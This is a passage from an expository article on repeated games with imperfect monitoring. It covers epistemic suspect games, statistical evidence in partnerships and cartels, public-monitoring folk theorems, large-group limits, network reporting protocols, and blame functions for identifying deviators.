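The suspect game assumes that the players always know the state, though they may not know who deviated. Bouyer drops this assumption. After each round, all the players receive the same public signal, and each remembers their own actions. The suspect game covers the special case in which the signal is the state.

Bouyer's three-player game with the green signal, described earlier, shows the difference. It has two rounds, and we'll call the players Bob, Ann and Carol. Each chooses a or b, and they agree that in the first round Bob will choose a, Ann b and Carol a.

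| First round | Actions of Bob, Ann and Carol | Position | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody deviates** | a, b, a | v₂ | Yellow |
| **Ann deviates** | a, a, a | v₁ | Yellow |
| **Bob deviates** | b, b, a | v₄ | Green |
| **Carol deviates** | a, b, b | v₅ | Green |

If Ann deviates, Bob and Carol see the yellow signal they expected. They don't know that the game is at v₁, so they act as they would at v₂. Bob could gain by choosing differently at v₁, but the strategies are still an equilibrium because he doesn't know he is there, and the game can reach v₁ only if Ann has already deviated.

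If the signal is green, Ann suspects both Bob and Carol, so she has to choose the same action at v₄ and v₅. In Bouyer's equilibrium she chooses a. The innocent suspect knows the position and helps her punish the deviator, so neither Bob nor Carol gains by deviating.

### Keeping track of what the players know

To analyse such games, Bouyer extends the suspect game to an epistemic game, which also tracks what the players know. It records where the game could be under each explanation of the signals, instead of a single state and a list of suspects.

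| Signal | If nobody deviated | If Ann deviated | If Bob deviated | If Carol deviated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yellow** | v₂ | v₁ | – | – |
| **Green** | – | – | v₄ | v₅ |

Eve now proposes a set of actions for every position in the record. A player who is innocent under two explanations can't tell them apart, so Eve must propose the same action for that player in both. After a green signal, she must propose the same action for Ann at v₄ and v₅, but she can propose different actions for Carol, who is innocent at v₄ and the deviator at v₅. After a yellow signal, the restriction applies to Bob and Carol instead.

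Adam replies by choosing a signal that the players could receive if at most one of them had deviated. The record then lists every position that fits this signal. One player's entry can contain several positions, because different deviations by the same player may produce the same signals.

Eve wins if the agreed play gives the players the intended payoffs and no player can get more by deviating alone in a way compatible with the signals. Bouyer proves that Eve can win exactly when the original game has a pure Nash equilibrium with those payoffs.

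The signal is public, so one record is enough for all the players. Innocent players differ only in that each knows they did not deviate. The deviator knows the exact position because they have worked out what everyone else would do.

The epistemic game can be exponentially larger than the original. With three players and ten positions, each player's entry could be any of 1,024 sets of positions, which gives more than a billion combinations. Bouyer notes that the argument used to limit the size of the suspect game can reduce this number, but the growth can still be exponential.

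A player who knows who deviated could also tell the others. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) adds this possibility to the model. Another game related to the suspect game handles solution concepts stricter than Nash equilibrium, but according to Bouyer it assumes that players see one another's actions.

### What an algorithm can decide

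A computer may be unable to find the equilibria even when they are described correctly. This depends on what the players observe and on whether the signals reveal their payoffs. Bouyer calls a payoff publicly visible if it depends only on the public signals, and privately visible if it also depends on the player's own actions.

| Signals | Payoffs | Can an algorithm always decide whether a suitable equilibrium exists? |
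|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Goals, publicly visible | Yes |
| **Public** | Long-run averages, publicly visible | Yes |
| **Public** | Long-run averages, privately visible | No, even with two players |
| **Different for each player** | Goals that each player's signals reveal | No, even with three players |

In the two decidable cases, the memory required grows at most exponentially with the size of the game. Bouyer also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for either case. In the case with goals, this holds even with two players and Büchi goals.

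If players receive different signals, two innocent players may have to act together without either knowing what the other has seen. This problem includes an older one, in which a team with incomplete information tries to reach a goal against an opponent. Earlier researchers had shown that no algorithm can always solve the older problem.

Privately visible averages create a different difficulty, which arises even when there is only one plausible deviator, because the punisher doesn't know the game's current position. Bouyer starts from another unsolvable problem, which is to decide whether a player who never sees the game's position can keep a long-run average above zero against an opponent who sees everything. Bouyer turns this into a game with a public signal in which the first player always gets 0 and the second gets the negative of the original average, so only the second has a reason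 to deviate. The new game has an equilibrium that gives the second player less than 0 exactly when the first player could have succeeded in the original game. An algorithm that could always find such equilibria would therefore solve the unsolvable problem.

This difficulty disappears when payoffs are publicly visible, meaning that they depend only on the signals. Every play that produces the same signals then gives a suspect the same payoff, so Eve can compare each suspect's payoff with what that player gets under the agreement, even if she doesn't know the position. If payoffs also depend on hidden actions, plays with different payoffs may produce the same signals, and Eve has to make sure that none of them rewards the deviator.

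With long-run averages, this could mean keeping a separate running total for every possible play, and these totals can grow without limit. Goals that players either reach or miss are easier to track, because a finite record can show how far each possible play has progressed towards them. Bouyer therefore expects that an algorithm could also handle goals whose results the players never see, but does not work out the construction.

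## What if the evidence is only statistical?

In the suspect game, a state that should not occur under the agreement proves that somebody has deviated. Real evidence is often weaker. A crop can fail even if every farmer worked, and a market price can fall because customers stayed at home. If every result is possible whatever the players do, a deviation only changes how likely each result is, so no result can prove that anyone deviated or clear anyone.

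### A partnership with bad luck

Suppose Ann and Bob run a joint project in every round. Each secretly works or shirks, and both then see only whether the project succeeded. Each partner gains 9 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and a partner who works also loses 6 in effort. The project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.4 if one shirks and 0.1 if both do. Their average payoffs are as follows.

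| | Bob works | Bob shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann works** | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| **Ann shirks** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, both shirk. If they repeat the project and agree to work, each can gain 1 by shirking. They can deter this only by reacting to failures, although one project in ten fails even when both work.

We first consider symmetric equilibria, in which the partners always act alike and so always expect the same future payoffs. Let v be the highest average payoff in any such equilibrium, and w the average payoff the partners can expect after a failure.

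1. Shirking once gains 1, which is worth 1 − δ as an average over the whole game.
2. It raises the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.6, which costs the shirker at most 0.5 × δ(v − w) in future payoffs.
3. To deter shirking, δ(v − w) must therefore be at least 2(1 − δ).
4. Partners who work still fail with probability 0.1, so v is at most 2(1 − δ) + δv − 0.1 × 2(1 − δ).

Subtracting δv from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ gives

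v = 2 − 1 × 0.1/(0.9 − 0.4) = 1.8.

The discount factor cancels out, so the partners lose 0.2 each however patient they are. They can reach 1.8 by holding a public lottery after each failure to decide whether to keep working or shirk forever. More patient partners can set a lower probability of ending the partnership, but they lose more if it ends, and the two effects balance exactly. Grim trigger, which ends the partnership at the first failure, becomes much worse as patience rises.

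| δ | Chance that a failure ends the partnership in the best equilibrium | Average payoff | Average payoff with grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 1.8 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.1% | 1.8 | 0.18 |

Keeping longer records wouldn't help, because v and w already allow for any later reaction to any sequence of results. Treating the partners differently wouldn't help either. A failure is equally likely whichever of them shirks, so it has to reduce the future payoffs of both. If their strategies depend only on the public results, they can't get more than 3.6 between them.

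Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin published an example of this kind in 1986, a repeated partnership in which some inefficiency remains at every discount factor. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) do a similar calculation for a seller tempted to cut quality. If the public record of the seller's quality is wrong 10% of the time, a trigger strategy gives the seller and the buyers a payoff of 0.875 each instead of 1, at any discount factor δ above about 0.59.

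### Price wars without cheating

Edward Green and Robert Porter used the same logic in 1984 to explain price wars. In their model, the firms in a cartel see the market price but not one another's output. The price may be low because a firm produced too much or because demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below a certain level, all the firms produce more for a while and then return to the agreement.

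In the partnership, this would mean shirking for a fixed number of rounds after each failure. At δ = 0.9, one round is too short to deter shirking, but two rounds are enough and leave each partner with an average payoff of 1.71.

In such an equilibrium, the players know that nobody has cheated. Ann knows that Bob had no reason to shirk, so she correctly attributes the failure to bad luck. But if the partners excused failures for this reason, shirking would go unpunished and both would start to do it, so they have to punish failures even when they know bad luck caused them.

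### Moving payoffs instead of destroying them

Each partner loses 0.2 because a failure reduces both their payoffs. Suppose now that Ann designs the product and Bob builds it, and that they can see whether the design or the construction caused a failure. The total probability of failure is the same as before.

| | Success | Design fault | Building fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
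| **Only Ann shirks** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Only Bob shirks** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A design fault still doesn't prove that Ann shirked, but it is more likely if she did. Suppose the partners agree that Ann will pay Bob an amount P after a design fault, and Bob will pay Ann P after a building fault.

If both work, each is as likely to receive P as to pay it, so the payments average out to zero for each of them. If Ann shirks, she pays P with probability 0.5 and receives it with probability 0.1, so she expects to lose 0.4P in the next round. This deters her if 0.4δP ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, P must be at least about 2.78.

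Ann could refuse to pay, but Bob would see her refuse, and both would then shirk forever. She prefers to pay if δ is at least 5/9. Each partner now averages 2, so the loss has disappeared. Innocent partners still sometimes pay because of bad luck, but their payment goes to the other partner.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show that patient players can do much the same without money by changing how they will play in future. For example, Ann might let Bob shirk in some later rounds. This is less efficient than paying him, because she loses 5 whenever he gains 1, but the transfers that patient players need are small, about 1 − δ as a share of the whole game. If the possible future payoffs form a region with a smooth boundary, moving that far along a tangent takes the players only about (1 − δ)² away from the boundary. This loss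 vanishes relative to the weight of a single round, 1 − δ, as δ approaches 1.

### When do signals separate the players?

The exact condition uses one matrix for each player, given an agreed action profile. The matrix has a row for each action the player could take and a column for each public result. Each row gives the probabilities of the results if the player takes that action and everyone else follows the agreement.

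- The profile has individual full rank for a player if the rows of that player's matrix are linearly independent, so that no row is a weighted combination of the others. The player then can't change actions, even at random, without changing the probabilities of the results.
- It has pairwise identifiability for two players if stacking their matrices gives a matrix whose rank is the sum of their separate ranks minus 1. (The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The 1 comes off because both matrices include the case where everyone complies.) Deviations by one player then never have the same effect as deviations by the other.
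- It has pairwise full rank if it satisfies both conditions.

In the original partnership, the stacked matrix for the agreement to work has the following rows, with the shared row written once.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Only Ann shirks** | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Only Bob shirks** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each partner's own matrix has rank 2, so individual full rank holds. Pairwise identifiability requires the stacked matrix to have rank 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, but its rank is 2. The matrix with design and building faults has rank 3, so it meets the requirement.

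It isn't enough for the rows to be different. If the project succeeded with probability 0.65 when only Bob shirked, his row would differ from Ann's. But the average of 0.9 and 0.4 is also 0.65, so Ann could produce the same probabilities by shirking at random in half the rounds, and the rank would still be 2.

The folk theorem for public monitoring makes three assumptions:

1. some action profile, possibly mixed, has pairwise full rank for every pair of players
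2. every pure action profile has individual full rank for every player
3. the feasible payoffs satisfy full dimensionality.

Sufficiently patient players can then support any payoff profile in the interior of the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs. They can do so in a perfect public equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on the public record and form a Nash equilibrium from every point onwards. Without the second assumption, the players can still support payoffs above those of a stage-game Nash equilibrium.

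One profile with pairwise full rank is enough because almost all mixed profiles then have it too. If the agreed actions don't separate two players' deviations, the players can randomise slightly and use a nearby profile that does.

According to a blog post titled *fudenberg levine and maskin* (2010), almost every game has a suitable profile if there are at least as many public results as any two players have actions between them. The post also quotes the three economists' explanation that the inefficiency in the Radner, Myerson and Maskin example depends on having few possible results.

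Later work relaxed some of what the players need to know. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) gives conditions for a folk theorem when players are unsure how actions affect the signals or even the payoffs. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* extends a folk theorem that doesn't rely on tuning future payoffs to the discount factor. The extension covers public monitoring if each player generates a separate signal, individual full rank holds and the players can use a public lottery.

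### Large groups

The number of results required by the blog post's condition doesn't depend on how many players there are. Four results are enough for a thousand players with two actions each. This is possible because the patience required in the theorem can depend on the number of players. A large group may need an unrealistic amount of patience.

Suppose the public signal shows only whether anyone defected. Without errors, this is enough to deter a thousand players as easily as two. But if each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the probability that 999 others all cooperate is about 0.00004. The signal almost always shows a defection, so one more defection has practically no effect on it.

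Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure a player's influence on the signals with differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists devised to protect people's data. Signals are (ε, γ)-differentially private if, whenever one player changes their action, the probability P of any event becomes some P′ with

e^(−ε)P′ − γ ≤ P ≤ e^ε P′ + γ.

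When ε and γ are small, no player can change the probability of any signal by much. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player who deviates then loses at most δ(ε + γ) in expected future payoffs, while a gain of g in the current round is worth (1 − δ)g. In a perfect public equilibrium, no player can therefore gain more in any round than

η = δ(ε + γ)/(1 − δ).

So the players must always play close to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If they receive private signals, a similar result holds for correlated equilibrium, in which players may base their actions on related private information.

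For example, suppose that 100,000 players see the share who cooperated, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of five percentage points. At δ = 0.9, η is less than 0.01, so the threat of punishment can't stop anyone from deviating for a larger gain than that.

### How much information does each player need?

Pai and colleagues hold the discount factor fixed, while Fudenberg and colleagues hold the number of players fixed. Sugaya and Wolitzky let both vary, along with the quality of the signals. In their model, each player's action produces an individual outcome with some noise, which is independent across players. The signal depends on the actions only through these outcomes.

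They measure the signal by its channel capacity C, the most that it can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the outcomes. C can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals, so a yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit. In any Nash equilibrium, the average amount that players could gain by deviating from the way they typically play is at most

K × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ),

where N is the number of players and K depends on the noise and the range of payoffs. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, almost nobody is giving up anything to cooperate. This holds for private signals too, and even if a mediator collects all the signals and advises the players.

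If players see only a market price or the level of a fish stock, C doesn't grow with the number of players. With a hundred times as many players, 1/(1 − δ) must then be about a hundred times as large, as when δ rises from 0.9 to 0.999. Online ratings avoid this problem because each seller has a separate rating, so the information grows with the number of sellers.

The bound is an average, so a few players can still resist large temptations. In the seller example, the buyers have no reason to deviate, so a signal about the seller alone is enough for any number of buyers.

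Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that the bound is nearly exact. Suppose each player's outcome becomes public with some fixed probability in every round, as in a random audit. A folk theorem then holds if (1 − δ)N log(N)/C is close to zero, so the necessary and sufficient conditions differ only by a factor of log(N). As in Friedman's theorem, the payoffs it covers are better than those of stage-game equilibria.

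The less often players face an audit, the larger the consequences must be. If the group audits ten of its thousand members in each round, the penalty for a bad result must be a hundred times as large as it would be if the group audited everyone. In the proof, players build up rewards and penalties over long blocks of rounds, and these determine their payoffs in the next block. Occasionally, a player by chance builds up more than the next block can deliver, and the incentives then fail for everyone. The probability that this happens to any of the N players must be small, which accounts for the extra factor of log(N).

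### Collective punishment in large groups

Such audits let the group target the players whose results are bad. To see how much worse a common punishment performs, suppose ten partners each make one part of a product. Each part is good with probability 0.9 if its maker works and 0.4 if its maker shirks. Each partner gets 3 times the fraction of the other partners who work, minus 1 if they work themselves. As before, each partner gets 2 if everyone works, gains 1 by shirking, and gets 0 if everyone shirks.

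The partners inspect all ten parts in every round. If at least a certain number are bad, the partners hold a lottery that may end cooperation for all of them.

| Bad parts that trigger the lottery | Chance of this when all work | Best average payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Cooperation fails | – |
| 2 | 26% | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 1.43 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.56 | 0.994 |
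| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.80 | 0.9999999991 |

Under a strict test, innocent partners are punished too often. A lenient test makes this rare, but one partner's shirking also rarely changes the test's result, so the punishment has to be enormous to deter it.

Suppose that the partners inspect only one part, chosen at random, and that its maker pays the other nine if the part is bad. Shirking raises the probability of paying by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so a payment of 20/δ deters it. If everyone shirks forever after a refusal to pay, the partners are willing to pay when δ ≥ 10/11, or about 0.91. Each partner then earns 2 on average. At δ = 0.91, the best collective test in the table gives each partner 1.18, although it uses ten times as many inspections.

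Sugaya and Wolitzky show how fast this disadvantage grows in equilibria where everyone's future payoffs move along a single line, as they do when all the players face the same punishment. They prove that 1/(1 − δ) has to grow almost exponentially with the number of players to support any substantial cooperation in such an equilibrium. This is true however accurate the signals are, because the players use them only to decide whether to punish everyone.

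This fits how some large groups operate. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each member's sales, and those who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky find no sign that members comply because they fear a price war, but they note that economists have not yet tested the prediction systematically.

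### Testing before punishing

When players agree to randomise, the evidence is statistical even if everyone sees every action. If Ann has promised to toss a coin in each round, a run of heads could be luck or a deviation. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), the players run a statistical test on each person's actions. As soon as any test finds a deviation, everyone switches permanently to a fixed Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

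The players know whose test failed, but the punishment is the same whoever it was. It is Friedman's common punishment with a statistical trigger, so the agreement must give every player at least the payoff of the equilibrium used as the punishment. The paper's abstract claims the result for any individually rational payoff, but its theorems cover only payoffs that meet this condition. Its real-world examples, audits of companies and drug tests for athletes, involve penalties on the individual instead.

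Capitaine and colleagues offer two tests. The "anytime" test updates a score for each player after every round by multiplying it by

(estimated probability of the action taken)/(agreed probability of that action).

The estimate comes from the player's earlier actions. When players follow the agreement, their scores do not rise on average. With N players, the group punishes when anyone's score reaches N/γ, so the probability of ever punishing an innocent group is at most γ. With three players and γ = 0.03, the threshold is 100. If Ann always shows heads, her score after n rounds is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), which first exceeds 100 in round 11.

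The guarantee against deviations is weaker because it covers only players who use the same wrong probabilities in every round, and it allows them a small gain. A player with a long innocent record might be able to deviate for some time before the score reflected it. The result is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium against a restricted set of deviations, and it isn't subgame perfect.

The "batch" test divides the game into blocks and compares each player's actions in a block with the agreed frequencies. Because each comparison uses only the current block, a player can't offset a deviation with good behavior in earlier blocks, and the test works against every kind of deviation. For any small ε, patient enough players have an equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, except after histories with a total probability of at most ε at any given time. Capitaine and colleagues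 introduce this condition as a weaker form of subgame perfection.

However, every block carries a small risk of a false alarm, so if the agreement requires everyone to randomise, the players will eventually punish one another by mistake with probability 1. This does little harm to their payoffs because it usually happens very late. The blocks are also extremely long. For three players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.16 million rounds per block, with 1 − δ between roughly 3 and 5 billionths.

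## Can the players find out who deviated?

A public test gives every player the same evidence. But in many groups each player sees only a few of the others, so news of a deviation has to pass from the witnesses to everyone who must help punish it, possibly through the deviator.

In *Repeated proximity games*, Renault and Tomala (1998) studied players who see only their neighbours' moves in a network. They proved that a folk theorem holds for every payoff function exactly when the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the others connected.

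### Why the news needs two routes

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol stand in a line with Bob in the middle, so Carol can learn about Ann's moves only from Bob. If he reports that Ann deviated, either she did or he is lying. Carol can't tell which, because any denial from Ann also has to pass through Bob. As in the transfer game, she has to respond the same way in both cases, so the agreement can fail if whatever hurts Ann helps Bob. In the working-paper version, Renault and Tomala explain that no single player can manipulate the information if and only if no player is essential for communication.

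The difficulty comes from lying rather than delay. *Repeated Games Played in a Network* (Kinateder, 2006) assumes that players pass on the history truthfully. A folk theorem then holds in any connected network, including the line, although slow news may rule out some equilibria when players are less patient.

Observation may also be one-way. Suppose Bob sees only Ann, Carol sees only Bob, and Ann sees only Carol. Only Bob sees Ann's moves, so Carol again can't tell a true accusation from a false one. Renault and Tomala show that the limit from their earlier three-player example still applies, so no equilibrium can give the first two players less than 2 in total.

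### Passing on lists of suspects

The players in Renault and Tomala's model can't talk, so they communicate through their moves. *Coverage games in small cells networks* (Le Treust, Tembine and colleagues, 2010) describes this procedure and applies it to small wireless base stations, which choose their transmission power and see only their neighbours' power levels.

After a deviation, the players divide time into blocks, and each player uses their moves in a block to encode a list of suspects. With five players, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible lists, so a player with two actions can encode any list in five rounds. After each block, the players compare lists with their neighbours, add new suspects and clear those who must be innocent.

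For example, suppose Ann, Bob, Carol, Dave and Emma sit in a ring in that order, and each sees the two players next to them. If Ann deviates, the others signal the following lists.

| Block | Bob | Carol | Dave | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Ann | Nobody | Nobody | Ann |
| **2** | Ann | Ann, Bob | Ann, Emma | Ann |
| **3** | Ann | Ann | Ann | Ann |

After the first block, Carol has heard only from Bob, so either Ann deviated or Bob is lying, and Carol lists both as suspects. Dave has heard only from Emma, so he lists Ann and Emma. In the second block Carol and Dave see each other's lists, and only Ann is on both. Ann can signal whatever she likes, but only Bob and Emma see her signals, and they saw her deviate.

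Suppose instead that Ann is innocent and Bob accuses her in the first block. Carol again suspects both of them. But she knows the network, so she knows when news of a deviation should reach her by the other route. If Ann had deviated, Emma would have signalled it in the first block and Dave would have passed it on in the second. Dave's list is empty, and neither Dave nor Emma can be hiding a deviation by Ann, because that would require a second deviator. Carol concludes that Ann is innocent and Bob lied.

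Ann already knows this and names Bob in the second block. Emma sees Ann's accusation and suspects Ann and Bob, while Dave sees Carol's list and suspects Bob and Carol. When Emma and Dave compare their lists in the third block, only Bob is on both.

According to Le Treust and colleagues, the procedure makes the deviator's identity common knowledge within n(2n − 5) rounds if there are n ≥ 3 players and each signals with two actions. The delay means that the players have to be more patient. Suppose that the procedure takes T rounds, that the deviator gets the highest payoff M throughout, and that the others then return to a stage-game equilibrium that pays y. If the agreement pays v, it is safe when

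δᵀ ≥ (M − v)/(M − y).

If the right side is 1/2, immediate punishment requires δ ≥ 0.5. With the procedure, δ must be at least 0.973 for five players and at least 0.995 for ten.

### When the witnesses may lie too

Carol assumes that only one player deviates in the whole game. This is enough for Nash equilibrium, but for the threat to be credible, Bob must also have a reason to report honestly after Ann deviates.

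*Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) therefore uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to players with private information. Different players may now deviate in different rounds, though still only one at a time. Players can send messages, but each must send the same message to all their neighbours. Laclau shows that if the feasible payoffs satisfy full dimensionality, a folk theorem for four players again holds exactly when the network is 2-connected.

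One such network is a square, in which Bob and Dave are both neighbours of Ann and Carol but not of each other. Suppose Ann deviates. Dave reports it to Carol, but Bob tells her that nothing happened. To settle such disputes, every message includes a key, a random number between 0 and 1.

1. Bob's false report reaches Ann and Carol, along with its key.
2. Ann sees that Bob has lied and sends his key to Dave.
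3. Dave sends the key to Carol.
4. Carol sees that it matches the key she received from Bob. Dave can't hear Bob and has no chance of guessing the number, so he must have got it from Ann. Carol therefore believes Dave.

Ann has to help expose her own deviation, but she gains nothing by refusing. If she refuses, she is the deviator in that round, so Bob and Dave both report honestly and Carol receives two matching reports. The full protocol takes five rounds because Dave might also lie in the third step.

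The keys don't work if Bob and Dave are neighbours too, because Dave then hears Bob's key directly. Everyone now hears both reports, though, and can see that they conflict, so the players can respond by slightly reducing Bob's and Dave's future payoffs. But if Bob is already being punished, he might invent a deviation by Ann to replace his punishment with this milder one, so a dispute has to restart his punishment. Dave might then hide a real deviation by Ann to prolong Bob's punishment, so Laclau adds a bonus for reporting.

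Laclau leaves the question open for most larger networks. Benso covers any number of players but assumes they can send different messages to different groups of neighbours. Bob can then send a key to Ann and Carol without Dave receiving it.

In a 2-connected network of three or more players, any two players lie on a common ring, so news can travel between them in both directions. Benso's protocol uses this. If the longest ring has m players, the protocol has m − 3 blocks of 2m − 3 rounds each. A player believes a neighbour who repeats the same report m − 1 times in a block, unless the key from the first of these messages arrives from the other direction. The repetitions give an honest player on the liar's other side enough time to send the key around the ring. If at most one player lies in each round, nobody comes to believe a false report and at least one more player learns the truth in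 every block. With a longest ring of ten players, the protocol has seven blocks and takes 119 rounds.

With keys, a less connected network can also be enough. *Fault Reporting in Partially Known Networks and Folk Theorems* (2011) shows that a suitable distribution of keys and a reporting protocol exist if and only if the network stays connected after any one link is removed. Two triangles that share a player meet this condition, although removing the shared player would disconnect them.

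In Laclau's other model, where players see only their own payoffs but can write to everyone, the strategies require deviators to confess. If a witness lies about who deviated, the deviator's confession corrects the report. When a player has only one neighbour, nobody else can check what that neighbour says, so if the two disagree, the players punish both. This is possible because no third player is a neighbour of both, so nobody has to choose one action that punishes both.

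### When is the deviator common knowledge?

The innocent players may all know who deviated and still fail to act together. Suppose Bob and Carol both know that Ann deviated, but Bob thinks Carol may not have noticed. If the punishment works only when they start it together, Bob may hesitate to punish Ann.

Berwanger and Ramanujam define common knowledge using a list of histories. The list contains the actual history, every history that some innocent player can't distinguish from it, every history that some innocent player can't distinguish from one of those, and so on. It is common knowledge that Ann deviated if she is the deviator in every history on the list. In the example, the list includes a history in which Carol noticed nothing, and therefore also one in which nobody deviated, so it is not common knowledge that Ann deviated.

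One question is whether an algorithm can construct strategies that always make the deviator's identity common knowledge. This problem can be turned into an exposure game, in which the players form a team against an opponent called Nature. Nature may do nothing, or it may secretly take over one player. The others then win only if they all name that player in the same round. They lose if anyone names the wrong player or if only some of them name the right one. Bob can therefore name Ann safely only if he is sure that Carol will too, which requires her to be sure about him, and so on. The team has a winning strategy exactly when the original players can make any deviator's identity common knowledge.

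### What an algorithm can construct

If players can't see the state of the game, no algorithm can always decide whether such strategies exist. Berwanger and Ramanujam prove this with a game in which Bob and Carol receive the same signal whether Dave or Emma deviates. To get a signal that identifies the deviator, Bob and Carol must work together, with limited information, to steer the game to a target state while the deviator tries to stop them. An algorithm that could decide whether they can succeed would solve the older team problem, which is known to be unsolvable.

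The problem becomes solvable if everyone always knows the state and only the actions are hidden. This includes repeated games, which have just one state. Berwanger and Ramanujam let Nature secretly choose a player at the start and decide later whether and when to interfere. The only hidden fact about the situation is then which player Nature chose, so there are only as many possibilities as players. Their algorithm tracks which possibilities each player can't rule out. There are finitely many such patterns, and the players' uncertainty can only shrink, so the algorithm can search the patterns as if the game had perfect information. If suitable strategies exist, it constructs some that need only finite memory.

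Berwanger and Ramanujam give the example of a network of devices that either beep or stay silent in each round. A silent device can hear whether at least one neighbour beeped, but not which one. The agreement might be that no more than a quarter of the devices beep at once. They point out that the network has to be 2-connected, because every deviation needs at least two witnesses and the news must reach everyone else by two separate routes.

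But this isn't enough. Suppose everyone in the square should be silent, but Bob beeps once. Ann and Carol hear a beep, but they would have heard the same if Dave had beeped. If Bob then goes back to following the agreement, nothing that happens later will reveal who beeped. Scheduling Bob or Dave to beep doesn't help, because the scheduled beep would hide a beep by the other.

In the ring of five, no two players have the same neighbours. Ann and Carol hear Bob's beep, while Ann and Dave hear Emma's, so the witnesses could identify the deviator by combining what they heard. But they can share what they heard only by beeping, and the deviator can beep too. The algorithm can determine whether some protocol lets them identify the deviator despite this.

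### When only the long record looks wrong

If the agreement tells players to randomise, every action may be allowed and only the long record may look suspicious. Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Deviator*, consider an observer who sees every action. The agreement's target is a set of records, one of which the players should almost certainly produce if they all comply. A blame function assigns the blame for each record outside the target to one player.

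For example, suppose Ann and Bob take turns tossing a fair coin and reporting the result. If the target is for half the results to be heads in the long run, the observer can check each player's results separately.

Suppose a counter starts at 10 and goes up by 1 after heads and down by 1 after tails. The target is for it to eventually reach 0, which happens with probability 1 if both players toss fairly. If it never does, who is responsible?

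If Ann cheats by reporting too many heads, the other players can detect it from her record alone. She can avoid this by reporting heads when the counter is close to 0 and tails when it is safely above 0. Her share of heads may then look normal.

The observer can catch her by looking at the square of the counter. If the counter is at s, a fair toss takes it to s + 1 or s − 1, and the average of their squares is

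[(s + 1)² + (s − 1)²]/2 = s² + 1.

Bob's fair tosses therefore raise the square by 1 on average. But if Ann keeps the counter above 0 without reporting too many heads, the counter must stay closer to 0 than it would with two fair coins, so her moves must offset the increases from his. The observer adds up the changes in the square separately for each player, dividing the change at step n by n log n so that later steps count for less. The honest player's total grows without limit, while the deviator's doesn't. Alon and colleagues prove that this test, run after checks for too many heads, identifies the deviator with probability 1.

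### Why there is always a way to assign blame

Their general theorem covers any target and any agreed way of randomising. Suppose that n players who all comply miss the target with a probability below ε. Then some blame function ensures that, whichever player deviates and however they do it, the probability of missing the target and blaming an innocent player is at most

2√((n − 1)ε).

With two players and ε = 0.0001, this is 2%. If complying players reach the target with probability 1, the probability of blaming an innocent player is 0.

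Individual accusations can be less than 98% reliable even when the bound holds. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and the target is to avoid two 1s. If both comply, they miss the target with probability 0.0001. If one of them always chooses 1 and the other complies, they miss it with probability 0.01, and the record of a miss is the same whoever deviated. If a rule blames Ann for two 1s and Bob is the deviator, every accusation is wrong, but the rule makes an accusation only 1% of the time. The example also shows that no general bound can shrink faster than √ε.

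The proof begins with an easier problem, in which the observer knows how Ann and Bob would each deviate but not which of them did.

1. For each record z that misses the target, let ℓ_A(z) be the probability of Ann's actions under her deviation divided by their probability under the agreement. Define ℓ_B(z) in the same way for Bob. The observer blames the player with the larger ratio.
2. Let E be the set of records for which the observer blames Bob. Let P₀, P_A and P_AB be the probabilities when nobody deviates, when only Ann does and when both do.
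3. On E, ℓ_A is no larger than ℓ_B. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, then gives

P_A(E)² ≤ P_AB(E) × P₀(E) ≤ ε.

If Ann deviates, the observer therefore blames Bob with a probability of at most √ε. The same argument works if Bob deviates.

The observer doesn't actually know how either player would deviate. Alon and colleagues therefore imagine a game against an adversary who chooses the deviator and the deviation. The observer has a good response to every plan the adversary could choose, even a random one. The minimax theorem for two-player games with opposed interests then implies that a single randomised rule works equally well against all plans. Replacing it with a rule that doesn't randomise at most doubles the error.

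This proves that a suitable blame function exists without showing how to find it. For example, two players might be supposed to steer a point around a grid so that it keeps returning to its starting place. The theorem guarantees a blame function for this game, but Alon and colleagues leave open the problem of describing one.

### Using blame in an equilibrium

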